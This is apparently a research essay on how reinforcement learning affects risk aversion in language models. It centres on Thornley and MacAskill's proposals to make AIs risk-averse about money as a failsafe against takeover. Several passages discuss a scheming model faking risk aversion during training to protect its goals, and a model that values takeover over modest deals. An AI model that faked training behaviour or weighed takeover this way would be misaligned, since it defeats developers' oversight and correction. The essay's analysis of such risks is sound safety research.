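Thornley and MacAskill accept part of the case for erosion. One of their methods for making AIs risk-averse is lottery training, in which a developer offers a model real choices, such as $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10, and trains it to choose as the target utility function would. In Appendix D of the Forethought report, they concede that only a fraction of training steps can go to these lotteries, because most must go to making the model capable. This capability training could reward risk attitudes that clash with the intended ones, which could undermine the lottery training or make the model behave unpredictably. They don't estimate how likely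 this is, but they give it as one reason for proposing payment-augmented reinforcement learning, which would combine the two kinds of training.

The one-logit example suggests why the proportions matter. On the same choice, the expected-return gradient is about five times as strong as the exponential one. If a developer mixed the two objectives at the same learning rate, the exponential objective would need about five-sixths of the weight just to stop the policy from gambling more. This calculation is pessimistic, since most capability tasks contain no such choice and a developer could give the lottery steps extra weight.

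Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion is quick to instil, so developers may be able to instil it before a model can scheme, that is, fake good behavior in training to protect its own goals. But the earlier they do this, the more capability training comes afterwards, and that training could erode the risk aversion.

They also expect training to reinforce the pursuit of resources, because models need resources to complete many of their tasks. That alone is compatible with CARA, since a CARA agent always prefers more money to less. But they allow that training might also make models what they call ambitious, meaning that the models assign high utility to large quantities of resources. This possibility is more serious, because an ambitious model would value a successful takeover much more than a modest payment.

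In the forum discussion of their proposal, one critic pointed out that some of the most valuable work for an AI, such as solving the alignment problem or coordinating a slowdown in AI development, would involve taking at least some risks to acquire resources. Thornley replied by comparing the AI to hedge fund traders, who can be cautious with their own money and bold with their employer's. To behave like these traders, the model has to keep the two attitudes separate while training rewards the bolder one. It may fail to do so if it learns a single method for all risky choices.

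Another critic described a pressure that comes from developers' decisions rather than from gradients. If a model accepts a deal and thereby reveals that it is misaligned, the company may be unwilling to deploy it and may keep retraining until it gets a model that refuses. Risk-averse models should be the most willing to accept modest deals, so this retraining would tend to weed them out. The critic thought it might also select for more worrying motives.

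Participants also disagreed about how much of a model's motivation risk-aversion training would change. One supporter of the proposal expected the effects to be local. Thornley agreed that many of the model's other drives might stay the same, but noted that risk aversion must carry over to situations very unlike training to serve as a failsafe. This makes it harder to argue that other training won't erode it. If training on small lotteries can affect a decision about takeover through shared parameters, training on capability tasks may affect it in the same way.

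Other parts of post-training may have the opposite effect. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion.

### What the argument assumes

The gradient calculation applies only if training includes trade-offs between average return and safety. If every reward is pass-or-fail, there is no such trade-off, because the best policy at any level of risk aversion is to maximize the chance of passing. Thornley and MacAskill expect future training to include more tasks with degrees of success, such as running a business that can be more or less profitable, which would make the trade-off more common.

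The calculation also assumes that reward is linear in the resource. A simulated business whose score is its final bank balance fits this assumption exactly. With the concave reward 1 − exp(−0.01 × dollars), the gradient on the coin flip would instead be about −0.014p(1 − p), so training would push the policy toward declining the flip.

Training must also be able to change the policy, which a KL penalty or a very low learning rate can prevent. Language models' risk attitudes seem easy to change when developers target them directly. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues got GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices by fine-tuning it on just 32 examples. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes risk preferences more effectively than prompting does.

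*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by Buchanan and Foster, comes closest to the one-logit model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that the gap between two options' logits matched the gap implied by a chosen risk attitude. When they aimed for a risk-aversion parameter of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, the model's choices on new questions implied 0.000087. When they aimed for 0.0045, the choices implied 0.00456. So fine-tuning can set this gap quite precisely, whether the target is cautious or nearly risk-neutral. But Buchanan and Foster trained on the risky choices themselves, so their result doesn't show that expected-return training on programming or mathematics would change the gap.

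## The case that expected-return training can leave or create risk aversion

Expected-return training favors the coin flip because its average reward is $10 higher. Many training tasks have no such gap, and in others the cautious option earns more on average. Training on those tasks can leave a cautious policy unchanged or make a bold one more cautious. The learning process can itself add caution, although some of that disappears with more data or a better algorithm.

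### Tasks where caution costs nothing

If the coin flip pays $70 instead of $100, its average is $35, the gradient is −5p(1 − p), and training pushes the policy toward the sure $40. A lot of ordinary prudence also raises the average return. For example, a coding agent that backs up a database before changing it spends a little time to avoid a larger average loss. Risk-neutral and CARA agents make the same choice in such cases, so the rewards don't favor either rule.

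A training run will usually mix these tasks with ones where caution lowers expected return. If a single logit controlled both the $70 flip and the $100 flip, the pressures to decline and to accept would cancel when a third of the choices offered the $100 flip. If fewer did, training would teach the policy to decline both. But this risk aversion lasts only while the network treats the two flips alike. Once it learns to tell them apart, it will decline the $70 flip and take the $100 one.

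Pass-or-fail rewards remove the pressure in a different way. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) often gives 1 for passing a test or matching a known answer, and 0 otherwise. If s is the chance of success, an agent with utility function u has an average utility of

u(0) + s × (u(1) − u(0)).

This increases with s for any increasing u, so risk aversion does not change the best policy. Training on mathematics problems with such rewards has no direct effect on how a model chooses between $40 and a coin flip. That fits what Ge and colleagues found in open models, though indirect effects through shared parameters remain possible.

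Pass-or-fail rewards can still make a model risk-averse or risk-seeking about money if passing depends on how much money it ends with. Suppose a model in a simulated business task chooses between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. If it needs at least $40 to pass, the sure amount always passes and the flip passes half the time, so training teaches the model to take the $40. If it needs $100, only the flip can pass, so training teaches the model to gamble, and would do so even if the gamble had only a 1% chance of winning. The developer may have picked the target without thinking about risk.

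The third condition is a reward that is concave in the resource, which can happen by accident, for example when a task caps the score. If the reward is the number of dollars won, up to a maximum of 60, the flip for $100 is worth 30 on average and the sure $40 is worth 40. More training makes the policy decline the flip more reliably, because declining is the best choice under that reward. But the policy is cautious only when a gamble could take its winnings past the cap. It would choose a flip for $60 over a sure $28, which the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would refuse. A developer who wants CARA behavior has to design the reward for it, as payment-augmented reinforcement learning would.

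### Ruin and limited budgets

Caution can also raise the average return if a loss prevents the agent from earning anything later. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads, but the first tails ends the episode. Gambling every time earns about $100 on average. The best policy takes the $40 in the first nine rounds and gambles only in the last, for an average of $410.

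Let V be the average amount the agent can still earn if it survives the current round. The flip pays $10 more on average than the sure amount but has a 50% chance of ending the episode, so declining is better whenever ½V is more than $10. In every round but the last, V is at least $50, so declining is better.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, develop a general theory of such problems. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the episode ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes and maximizes its expected total reward. They prove that it behaves risk-neutrally when its budget is large enough that it is in no danger of running out. With a small budget and many rounds left, it tends to choose whatever makes survival most likely.

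However, an agent with a small budget and few rounds left can become reckless. If its budget is 10, it can't lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 point. It can give a moderate answer, with a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. Or it can give a very detailed answer, with a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. On average, these options add 1, 7 and 4.5 points. But if satisfaction is 10 and one round remains, the assistant's own expected rewards are 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the very detailed answer. When a long conversation lies ahead, it starts by asking for more detail and switches to moderate answers once satisfaction is above 20.

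A developer can't fix the reckless behavior by increasing the penalty for the worst outcome, because the agent never experiences the part of the penalty beyond its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest increasing the reward for a safer alternative, where one exists, or making the agent plan over a longer period.

They also gave a version of the problem to five language models. Each model had $1 and could choose between a sure $1 and a coin flip to win or lose $10, and the game would end if it ran out of money. With three rounds, starting with the flip gives an average final balance of $6.875, against $6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. With ten rounds, starting with the sure dollar gives the higher average, $11 against $10. The three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the flip in the short game and the sure dollar in the long one. When told to answer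 quickly, they chose the sure dollar in the short game too. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, always took the sure dollar.

This was an informal test of a few prompts and didn't involve any training. One of the correct answers also came from faulty reasoning. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss even when the player had less than $10. Still, the test suggests that the cautious choice can come from a shallow calculation that more reasoning overturns.

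Caution of this kind survives unlimited data and perfect optimization because it maximizes expected return. But it varies with the agent's budget, unlike the caution of a CARA agent, whose choices do not depend on its wealth. An AI that learned caution from the danger of running out of resources might well become bolder as it acquired more of them, which is a poor property in a safeguard against takeover.

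### Exploration and early bad luck

Exploration during training can make risky actions worse than they would otherwise be. In an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for every step and 100 for falling off, which also returns it to the start. The route along the edge takes 13 steps, while a safe route further away takes 17. The agent moves at random 10% of the time, so on each of the ten squares directly above the cliff it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. It therefore falls on more than a fifth of its crossings along the edge.

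The algorithm Sarsa, which includes the random moves when it estimates returns, learns the safe route. Q-learning estimates the return of always taking the best action afterwards, so it learns the edge route and falls more often during training. As long as the random moves continue, the safe route has the higher average return, so more data will not change what Sarsa learns. If the randomness gradually falls to zero, both algorithms learn the edge route.

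Language models usually keep some randomness in deployment, so they might permanently retain some caution about their own slips. But this mechanism wouldn't teach a model to take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, because the outcome of the flip doesn't depend on how steadily the model acts.

Bad luck early in training can create risk aversion more directly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They propose it as an alternative explanation for apparent risk aversion in people and organizations. A learner that avoids whatever has gone badly never gets the evidence that would correct an unlucky first impression, but it does correct a lucky one because it keeps choosing that option.

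Suppose a learner tries the sure $40 and the coin flip once each, then always picks the option with the higher recorded average. It never flips again if the first flip comes up tails. After a first heads it keeps flipping, but it stops permanently if its average drops below $40. About 75% of such learners eventually settle on the $40, although the flip averages $50. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that a bias remains even if bad results make the learner try an option less often rather than abandon it.

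Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the best recorded average but sometimes picks at random. They prove that when a sure payoff and a symmetric gamble have the same average, the probability of choosing the sure payoff approaches 1, provided the random choices become rarer but never stop. If the gamble has a higher average, the algorithm eventually learns to choose it, though in their simulations the risk aversion lasted a long time.

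They also show that the bias can be removed by giving more weight to payoffs from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose, or by adding a bonus to the estimates for options it has rarely tried. With the first method, dividing each payoff by the square root of its option's probability made the algorithm risk-neutral, but dividing by the probability itself made it risk-seeking.

Policy-gradient training can have a milder version of this problem, although it keeps no such record of averages. A run of lost flips makes the policy gamble less, which slows its recovery. A developer who stops training early may be left with a policy that is cautious because of bad luck.

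### Group-normalized updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, can produce caution through the way it scales rewards. It samples several responses to the same prompt and weights each one by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the direction of training.

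Suppose a model can take a sure $40 or a gamble with a 1% chance of $10,000. The gamble averages $100, so its expected return is $60 higher. If four responses in a group of eight take the $40 and the other four gamble, all four gambles have a 96.1% chance of losing, and there is a 3.9% chance that exactly one wins.

| Response | No win: mean subtracted | No win: also divided | One win: mean subtracted | One win: also divided |
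|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost gamble | −20 | −1 | −1,270 | −0.38 |
| Sure $40 | +20 | +1 | −1,230 | −0.37 |
| Won gamble | – | – | +8,730 | +2.65 |

When only the mean is subtracted, the rare win outweighs the frequent losses. The four gambles receive a combined weight of −80 in a typical group and +4,920 in a group with one win, for an average of about +120 across groups. Dividing by each group's standard deviation changes these weights to −4 and +1.49, and the average to about −3.8. Training therefore pushes the model toward the sure $40.

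When one reward of x is far above the other seven, its size barely affects how many standard deviations it is from the mean. Its distance from the mean is about 7x/8 and the standard deviation is about √7 × x/8, so the ratio is about √7, or 2.65, whether x is ten thousand or ten billion. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives a slightly lower limit of (n − 1)/√n for n rewards, using a different version of the standard deviation.

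The division reduces the influence of any rare extreme result, including disasters, so this effect only resembles risk aversion. The mirror image of the previous choice is between a sure payoff of nothing and a gamble that wins $40 in 99% of cases and loses $9,960 otherwise. The gamble loses $60 on average, yet GRPO favors it by exactly the same margin as in the previous choice. The division also doesn't preserve a preference for the sure $40 in the original choice between $40 and a coin flip for $100. In a group of two, the expected update is zero because the flip is as likely to beat the $40 as to lose to it. In larger groups, the update favors the flip.

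Several recent papers confirm that the bias can go either way. Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, calculates the exact update for a choice between a sure reward of 0.9 and an 80% chance of 1. With eight responses per group, the update favors the gamble, even though its average reward is lower. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) examines a model that can answer a question or abstain. The reward rule makes answering worthwhile only above 81.8% confidence, as would happen if a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4.5. With GRPO, a simple policy learned to answer whenever its confidence was above 50%, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removed the caution that expected-return training would have taught.

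Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same thing when they trained models to predict chance events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. If an event has an 80% chance, predicting 99% instead of 80% gains about 0.2 when the event happens and loses about 3 when it doesn't, so it is a bad gamble. In a simulation, GRPO still pushed predictions to 1% or 99%. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division.

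In Wang's experiments, agents in a simulated household received 10 points for completing a task and a small reward for predicting what they would observe next, which could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, the division magnified the small differences in prediction reward. The agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Reducing the prediction reward tenfold didn't help, but removing the division restored normal performance. The agents were pursuing a reward for predictability and had no aversion to risk as such, though an observer might have called them extremely timid.

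Larger groups usually reduce the bias. *SocialRL* (2026) derives an error that is inversely proportional to group size. In Gupta's example, the update has the correct direction with 32 responses per group. Rare prizes require far larger groups. For a model that gambles half the time on the 1% chance of $10,000, the update begins to favor the gamble at roughly 650 responses per group.

There is an exception when all the gambles in a group share one result, which can happen if a system reuses a tool's random output to save money. Gupta proves that, at any group size, the expected update then depends on how often the gamble beats the sure amount minus how often it falls short. For the 1% gamble the difference is −98 percentage points, so collecting more responses doesn't help. Bereket and Leskovec's predictions have a similar problem, since every response in a group faces the same event.

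Pass-or-fail rewards avoid most of this. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that for a single problem with such rewards, the division changes the size of the expected update but not its direction. It also shows that the direction can change with other rewards, using an example with three actions whose rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Even with pass-or-fail rewards, the division changes how much weight each problem gets. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups maximizes an arcsine function of the success rate, not the success rate itself. Gaining one percentage point on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as gaining one on a problem it solves half the time. This affects which problems the model gets better at, but has no obvious connection with its attitude to money.

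Developers can leave the division out, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. In Gupta's model, the expected update is then the true gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy scores and made little difference on pass-or-fail mathematics. A developer who relies on GRPO's accidental caution could therefore lose it by making a routine improvement to the algorithm.

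### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some training objectives encourage a model to gamble even when the gamble has the lower average reward. One such objective rewards the model for the best of k attempts at a problem, so that it keeps trying varied approaches. Failed attempts don't lower the reward as long as one attempt goes well.

Suppose a model can choose a sure $40 or a 25% chance of $100. The sure $40 has the higher expected return, since the gamble averages $25. But if only the better of two attempts counts (k = 2), choosing the sure amount twice yields $40, gambling twice averages $43.75, and doing one of each averages $55. If the model makes its two attempts independently, its best policy is to gamble about 57% of the time. Better optimization brings the policy closer to this mixture, so the gambling does not result from poor training.

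With pass-or-fail rewards, the objective favors variety. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which is which. With a single attempt, it should always use the first method. With two independent attempts, it should use the first method 60% of the time and the second 40%, which raises its chance of solving the problem at least once from 60% to 76%.

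*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives gradient estimates for both pass-or-fail and continuous rewards, and reports that the method restarts learning on hard problems where ordinary training stalls. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a more stable estimate for continuous rewards. The number of attempts k can decrease during training. If it falls to 1, the last stage is ordinary expected-return training, which would push the model back from the 25% gamble to the sure $40. On the original coin flip, though, both stages push the model toward gambling.

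## The proposal to pay models so that expected return rewards risk aversion

Expected-return training favors caution about money when reward is a concave function of money. But developers choose most rewards to make a model capable, and may not want to change them to shape its attitude to money. In Appendix D of their Forethought report, Thornley and MacAskill propose keeping those rewards and setting payments to suit them. In their method, payment-augmented reinforcement learning (PARL), the developer pays the model real money during ordinary capability training, shows it each payment, and lets it spend the money, subject to some vetting. The developer sizes the payments so that the policy with the highest expected return is also the best policy for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

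### The payment rule

Let rₜ be the reward at step t, Pₜ the payment, and Aₜ the model's wealth after that payment. Without discounting,

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + Pₜ.

The target utility function is u(A) = 1 − exp(−αA). Each payment should raise this utility in proportion to the reward at that step:

u(Aₜ) − u(Aₜ₋₁) = βrₜ,

where β is a positive scale factor that the developer picks (it has nothing to do with the β of the entropic risk measure). When these equations are added up over an episode of T steps, the intermediate utilities cancel, which leaves

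u(A_T) = u(A₀) + βG,

where G is the return. Final utility is a positive affine function of return: a positive constant times the return, plus another constant. The same relation holds between the averages, so expected utility and expected return rank all policies in the same order. Any change to the policy that raises one also raises the other.

To find the payment, substitute the CARA function into the second equation:

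exp(−αAₜ₋₁) × (1 − exp(−αPₜ)) = βrₜ.

Solving for Pₜ gives

Pₜ = −(1/α) ln(1 − βrₜ exp(αAₜ₋₁)).

If training discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and the developer wants the model to discount later payments by η per step, the developer replaces rₜ with γᵗ⁻¹rₜ and divides the whole payment by ηᵗ⁻¹.

The logarithm is defined only when the expression in brackets is positive, so the developer has to cap both reward and wealth and then choose a small enough β. With α = 0.01, β = 0.25 and no initial wealth, three successive rewards of 1 produce payments of $28.8, $40.5 and $69.3, which grow because each extra dollar adds less utility. A fourth reward of 1 would have to raise utility to exactly 1, which no finite payment can do. Negative rewards produce fines.

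A CARA agent's choices don't depend on its other wealth, so the developer can start the rule from A₀ = 0 without knowing how much money the model already has or expects to receive.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that a developer can convert an expected-utility objective into an expected-return one if the agent's state includes a running total and the discounting meets a certain condition. Objectives that are not expected utilities, such as CVaR at a fixed τ, cannot be converted, so a developer could not simply substitute CVaR for CARA.

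### A sure $32.2 or a coin flip for $69.3

In a task with one step, α = 0.01, β = 0.5 and no initial wealth, a reward of 1 pays −100 × ln(0.5), or about $69.3. A reward of 0.55 pays about $32.2, and a reward of 0 pays nothing. The model can take a sure reward of 0.55 or flip a coin for a reward of 1 or 0. The flip's average reward is 0.5, so expected-return training teaches the model to take the 0.55. The model thus turns down a gamble that pays $34.7 on average for a sure $32.2. A CARA agent would do the same, because its certainty equivalent for the flip is $28.8.

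Many choices would not distinguish this model from one that maximizes average pay. If the sure reward were 0.45, both would flip the coin, and if it were 0.7, neither would. They disagree only when the sure reward is between 0.5 and about 0.586. The width of that range depends on β:

| β | Pay for a reward of 1 | Average pay from the flip | Sure rewards where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.01 | $0.50 | 0.500 to 0.501 |
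| 0.5 | $69.3 | $34.7 | 0.500 to 0.586 |
| 0.99 | $460.5 | $230.3 | 0.500 to 0.909 |

A developer can use β to keep the payments small, but small payments are almost proportional to reward, so training on them teaches the model almost nothing about risk. Long tasks have a similar problem. If an episode has 100 steps, each worth up to 1, β must be below 0.01, and a gamble on one early step falls in the top row of the table. The model can still learn about risk from gambles that affect much of the episode's return.

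Useful payments could be expensive. A million episodes at an average of $30 would cost $30 million. The developer could reduce the cost by paying out on a random 1% of episodes. This wouldn't change how a CARA agent ranks policies, because the chance of payment doesn't depend on the model's choices. Thornley and MacAskill also point out that an aligned AI would probably spend its pay on things its developers value.

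Under PARL, training can still reward gambles with money inside a task. Suppose a simulated business offers a choice between $40 and a coin flip for $100, and the reward is the simulated dollars divided by 100. Training still teaches the model to flip the coin. With β = 0.5, the model's own pay is $22.3 for the sure option and either $69.3 or nothing for the flip. A CARA agent values that flip at $28.8, so flipping is correct for an agent that is risk-averse about its pay. Even under PARL, then, the model has to keep its attitude to the simulated money separate from its attitude to its own pay, as the hedge fund traders do.

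### Lotteries with known odds

Resource lottery training (lottery training for short) is more direct, because it teaches the model from the gambles themselves. After each choice, the developer runs the chosen gamble and lets the model spend its winnings. Whether the model should choose $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10 depends on the target utility function. With α = 0.01 it should gamble, because the gamble's certainty equivalent is about $4.88. Thornley and MacAskill would vary the prizes, the probabilities, the number of options, the model's starting wealth and the surrounding story.

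Lottery training occupies only part of a run, and it also requires the developer to know what probabilities the model assigns to the outcomes. Those are easy to know for a roulette bet but hard to know when a model is deciding, for example, whether to rewrite a program from scratch. Thornley and MacAskill worry that a model trained only on clear odds might be risk-averse about roulette bets but not about rebellion.

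PARL can run throughout capability training, and the developer only has to observe the rewards, because the environment's true odds determine which policy earns the most on average even if nobody knows them. Lottery training has the advantage that the correct choice depends on the dollar amounts, so the model can't reliably make it while ignoring them, whereas under PARL it often can. The methods are compatible, and Thornley and MacAskill suggest that companies could use both.

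### Tasks that only pass or fail

When return has only two possible values, the best policy is the same for every risk attitude, so PARL cannot train risk aversion in these cases. Thornley and MacAskill give three replies.

Training described as pass-or-fail usually includes other adjustments, such as length penalties, rewards for correct formatting and rewards for intermediate steps. Suppose a short answer passes 80% of the time, while a long one passes 98% of the time but always loses 0.15 to a length penalty. The long answer has the higher average reward, 0.83 against 0.80. With β = 0.5, however, the long answer earns about $54.1 on average and the short one $55.5. Training therefore teaches the model to accept slightly lower average pay for a more reliable result.

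Another reply is that the developer can let the model bet on its own success, for example by staking half a point of reward at even odds that it will pass. The bet raises expected reward only if the chance of passing is above 50%. With β = 0.5, winning the bet raises the model's pay from $69.3 to $138.6, and losing it costs $22.3, so a model that maximized average pay would bet whenever its chance of passing was above about 24%. Training would teach it to decline bets when that chance is between about 24% and 50%. The developer needs to see only the bet and the result. However, these bets change the rewards available in the task, so this version of PARL no longer leaves capability training entirely unchanged.

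Finally, Thornley and MacAskill reply that they expect future training to include graded tasks. More such tasks seem likely, but on this reply the method's usefulness depends on how developers build their training environments.

### Models that ignore their pay

But the equation u(A_T) = u(A₀) + βG also makes pay a function of reward, so a model that values only reward, and not money, scores exactly as well as one with CARA preferences over money. PARL changes what the model sees but not how training scores its actions. In the one-step example, expected-return training would therefore teach the model to take the 0.55 whether or not anyone paid it $32.2.

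PARL penalizes a model that acts on risk-neutral preferences about its pay. Such a model chooses the coin flip and loses 0.05 of reward on average. Training can correct this by making the model risk-averse about money or by making it disregard money when it chooses, and both corrections earn the same return.

They would have very different results in deployment. A model that has learned to disregard money has no reason to accept $394 for its cooperation. The developer could offer it reward instead, but that is close to the "points" scheme that Thornley and MacAskill reject.

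Several features of training might lead a model to care about pay. The most promising is the drive to acquire resources, which Thornley and MacAskill expect training to reinforce and would rather shape than try to prevent. But that drive need not extend to PARL's payments, which don't increase the model's reward unless it can spend them on the task. If it could buy extra computing time during an episode, for instance, money would help it earn reward, and the developer would have to account for that spending in the payment rule.

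Payments can also inform a model that can't observe its reward directly. A payment of $69.3 indicates that a step went well, and in a long episode the model can use this to adjust what it does next. Training may therefore teach the model to attend to its pay, though the model might treat pay only as a gauge of success and not want the money.

Thornley and MacAskill make a further argument that applies to any training in resource choices. A model must be risk-neutral about money if it wants only paperclips, values them risk-neutrally, knows that each dollar buys one more paperclip, and acts rationally on its beliefs. If training makes it risk-averse about money, its values, beliefs or rationality must have changed. False beliefs or irrationality would hurt it on other tasks, so Thornley and MacAskill expect its values to change. The weakness of this argument is that a training choice can affect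 more than the model's bank balance. If a paperclip maximizer expected training to modify it for choosing the flip, it could take the sure 0.55 to protect its goal, without any change in its values, beliefs or rationality. Thornley and MacAskill recognize this possibility, and expect a model to try to fake its way through risk-aversion training if it is already scheming and assigns high utility to large quantities of resources.

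They hope that simplicity will favor a risk-averse model over a schemer, since the CARA function is only slightly more complex than a straight line and a schemer has to track both its real goal and its pretended one. But a model that pursues reward and ignores its pay needs neither a utility function over dollars nor a pretended goal, so on simplicity alone it looks like a stronger competitor than the schemer.

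### Objections from readers

In the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought report, one critic thought generalization was probably the most important disagreement. Thornley replied, among other things, that PARL makes it easy to reward the right choices and that companies could apply it to all their reinforcement learning. This answers the worry that developers will reward the wrong behavior, but it doesn't settle what a model will learn from correct rewards. Training can produce a model that ignores its pay even when every payment is correct.

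Another critic objected that an AI might fake risk aversion during training. Running PARL throughout training would fit Thornley and MacAskill's plan to instil risk aversion before a model can scheme, but a model that started scheming later could satisfy PARL just by maximizing reward. The same critic considered the proposal a large and risky departure from current practice. PARL itself requires few changes to training, since it leaves the reward function alone and adds one item to the model's observations, though the company would also need a credible way to pay its models.

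A commenter on the EA Forum, where the Forethought report also appeared, argued that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI any particular preferences, and that a developer who could make it risk-averse could presumably make it not want paperclips. Thornley replied that he was unsure whether the training would work on a superintelligence, but thought the chances were good enough to justify trying. He thought they were somewhat better for less powerful AIs, which could help align later ones. The report describes risk aversion as a broader target than full alignment, because a developer can tolerate a model that wants paperclips as long as the model is risk-averse.

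PARL also inherits any mistakes in the rewards, so if a coding task accidentally rewards cheating, PARL pays the model to cheat. Thornley and MacAskill think cheating and risk aversion are compatible in principle, but they want experiments to test whether learning to cheat makes a model less risk-averse.

### No published trials so far

No one appears to have published a trial of PARL. Thornley has co-authored two experimental papers on risk aversion in language models, but neither tests it. Dhoot and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues compared training on worked answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it runs. Dhoot and colleagues added character training, in which a model learns to behave as though a written description of a risk-averse character were always in its prompt. The benchmark has models imagine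 having a bank account, so it doesn't test the effect of real payments either.

A trial would need to include choices where higher pay does not bring higher reward. After PARL training, for example, a developer could offer two options with the same reward and different payments. A model that had learned to ignore its pay would have no consistent preference between them, while one that wanted money would take the larger payment. The developer could then offer gambles over pay, with reward held fixed, to see whether the model was risk-averse about money or merely wanted more of it. In the EA Forum discussion, Thornley suggested giving a model $1,000 to spend as it liked to find out what it wanted, and the same test might show whether it wanted the money at all.

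## The case for applying risk aversion at decision time

Payment-augmented training still relies on the trained network having the right attitude to risk. The alternative is to train the network only to predict what each action might return, and to use a separate rule, which training does not adjust, to pick an action from those predictions. If the rule is risk-averse, the developer can keep training the network to predict better without changing the rule.

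A cautious decision rule needs a distributional value function, which estimates how likely each possible return is. An ordinary value function isn't sufficient because it stores only average returns.

### Learning the whole distribution

A value function Q(x, a) estimates the average return from taking action a in situation x and following the policy afterwards. Algorithms learn it from the Bellman equation,

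Q(x, a) = E[R] + γE[Q(X′, A′)],

where R is the next reward, γ is the discount factor, and X′ and A′ are the next situation and action. The estimate for one situation therefore builds on the estimate for the next. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, study the same equation without the averages:

Z(x, a) =ᵈ R + γZ(X′, A′).

Here Z is the random return, and =ᵈ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. For a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly brings any initial guess closer to the true distribution. If the policy changes during training so that it always takes the action with the highest average return, only the averages are sure to settle quickly. Suppose the agent will later choose between nothing and a coin flip that wins $1.01 or loses $0.99. If its estimates of the flip's payoffs are two cents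 too low, doing nothing looks better. The average predicted one step earlier then changes by only a cent, but the predicted distribution changes from winning or losing about a dollar to a certain zero.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent the distribution of returns by a list of quantiles. The quantile at level ω is the amount that the return falls below with probability ω. With four quantiles, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%, the midpoints of four equal slices of the range from 0 to 100%. After each observed return, training raises each estimate by a step proportional to ω if the return was higher, or lowers it by a step proportional to 1 − ω if the return was lower. At the 12.5% level, a downward step is seven times as large as an upward one, so the estimate settles where one return in eight falls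 below it. For the coin flip, the lower two estimates settle at $0 and the upper two at $100.

The implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the level ω as an input, so it can estimate any quantile. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use it to score actions by a distorted average of quantiles,

Q_g(x, a) = E[Z_g(ω)(x, a)], with ω drawn evenly from 0 to 1,

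where the subscript g(ω) is the level of the quantile and the function g determines which quantiles count most. If g(ω) = ω, this is the plain average. If g(ω) = τω, the draws come only from the lowest fraction τ of the distribution, and the score is CVaR. Other functions give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. The learned distribution has no risk attitude of its own, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats the conversion of a distribution into a single score as a separate step.

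### Choosing by the worst quarter

Suppose a network has learned four quantiles for each of three options: a sure $40, the coin flip for $100, and a contract with variable pay. The last three columns give each option's average, its CVaR at τ = 0.25, and its certainty equivalent for a CARA agent with α = 0.01.

| Option | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | Average | CVaR | CARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
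| Sure amount | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Coin flip | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $0 | $38.0 |
| Contract | $20 | $45 | $65 | $90 | $55 | $20 | $51.7 |

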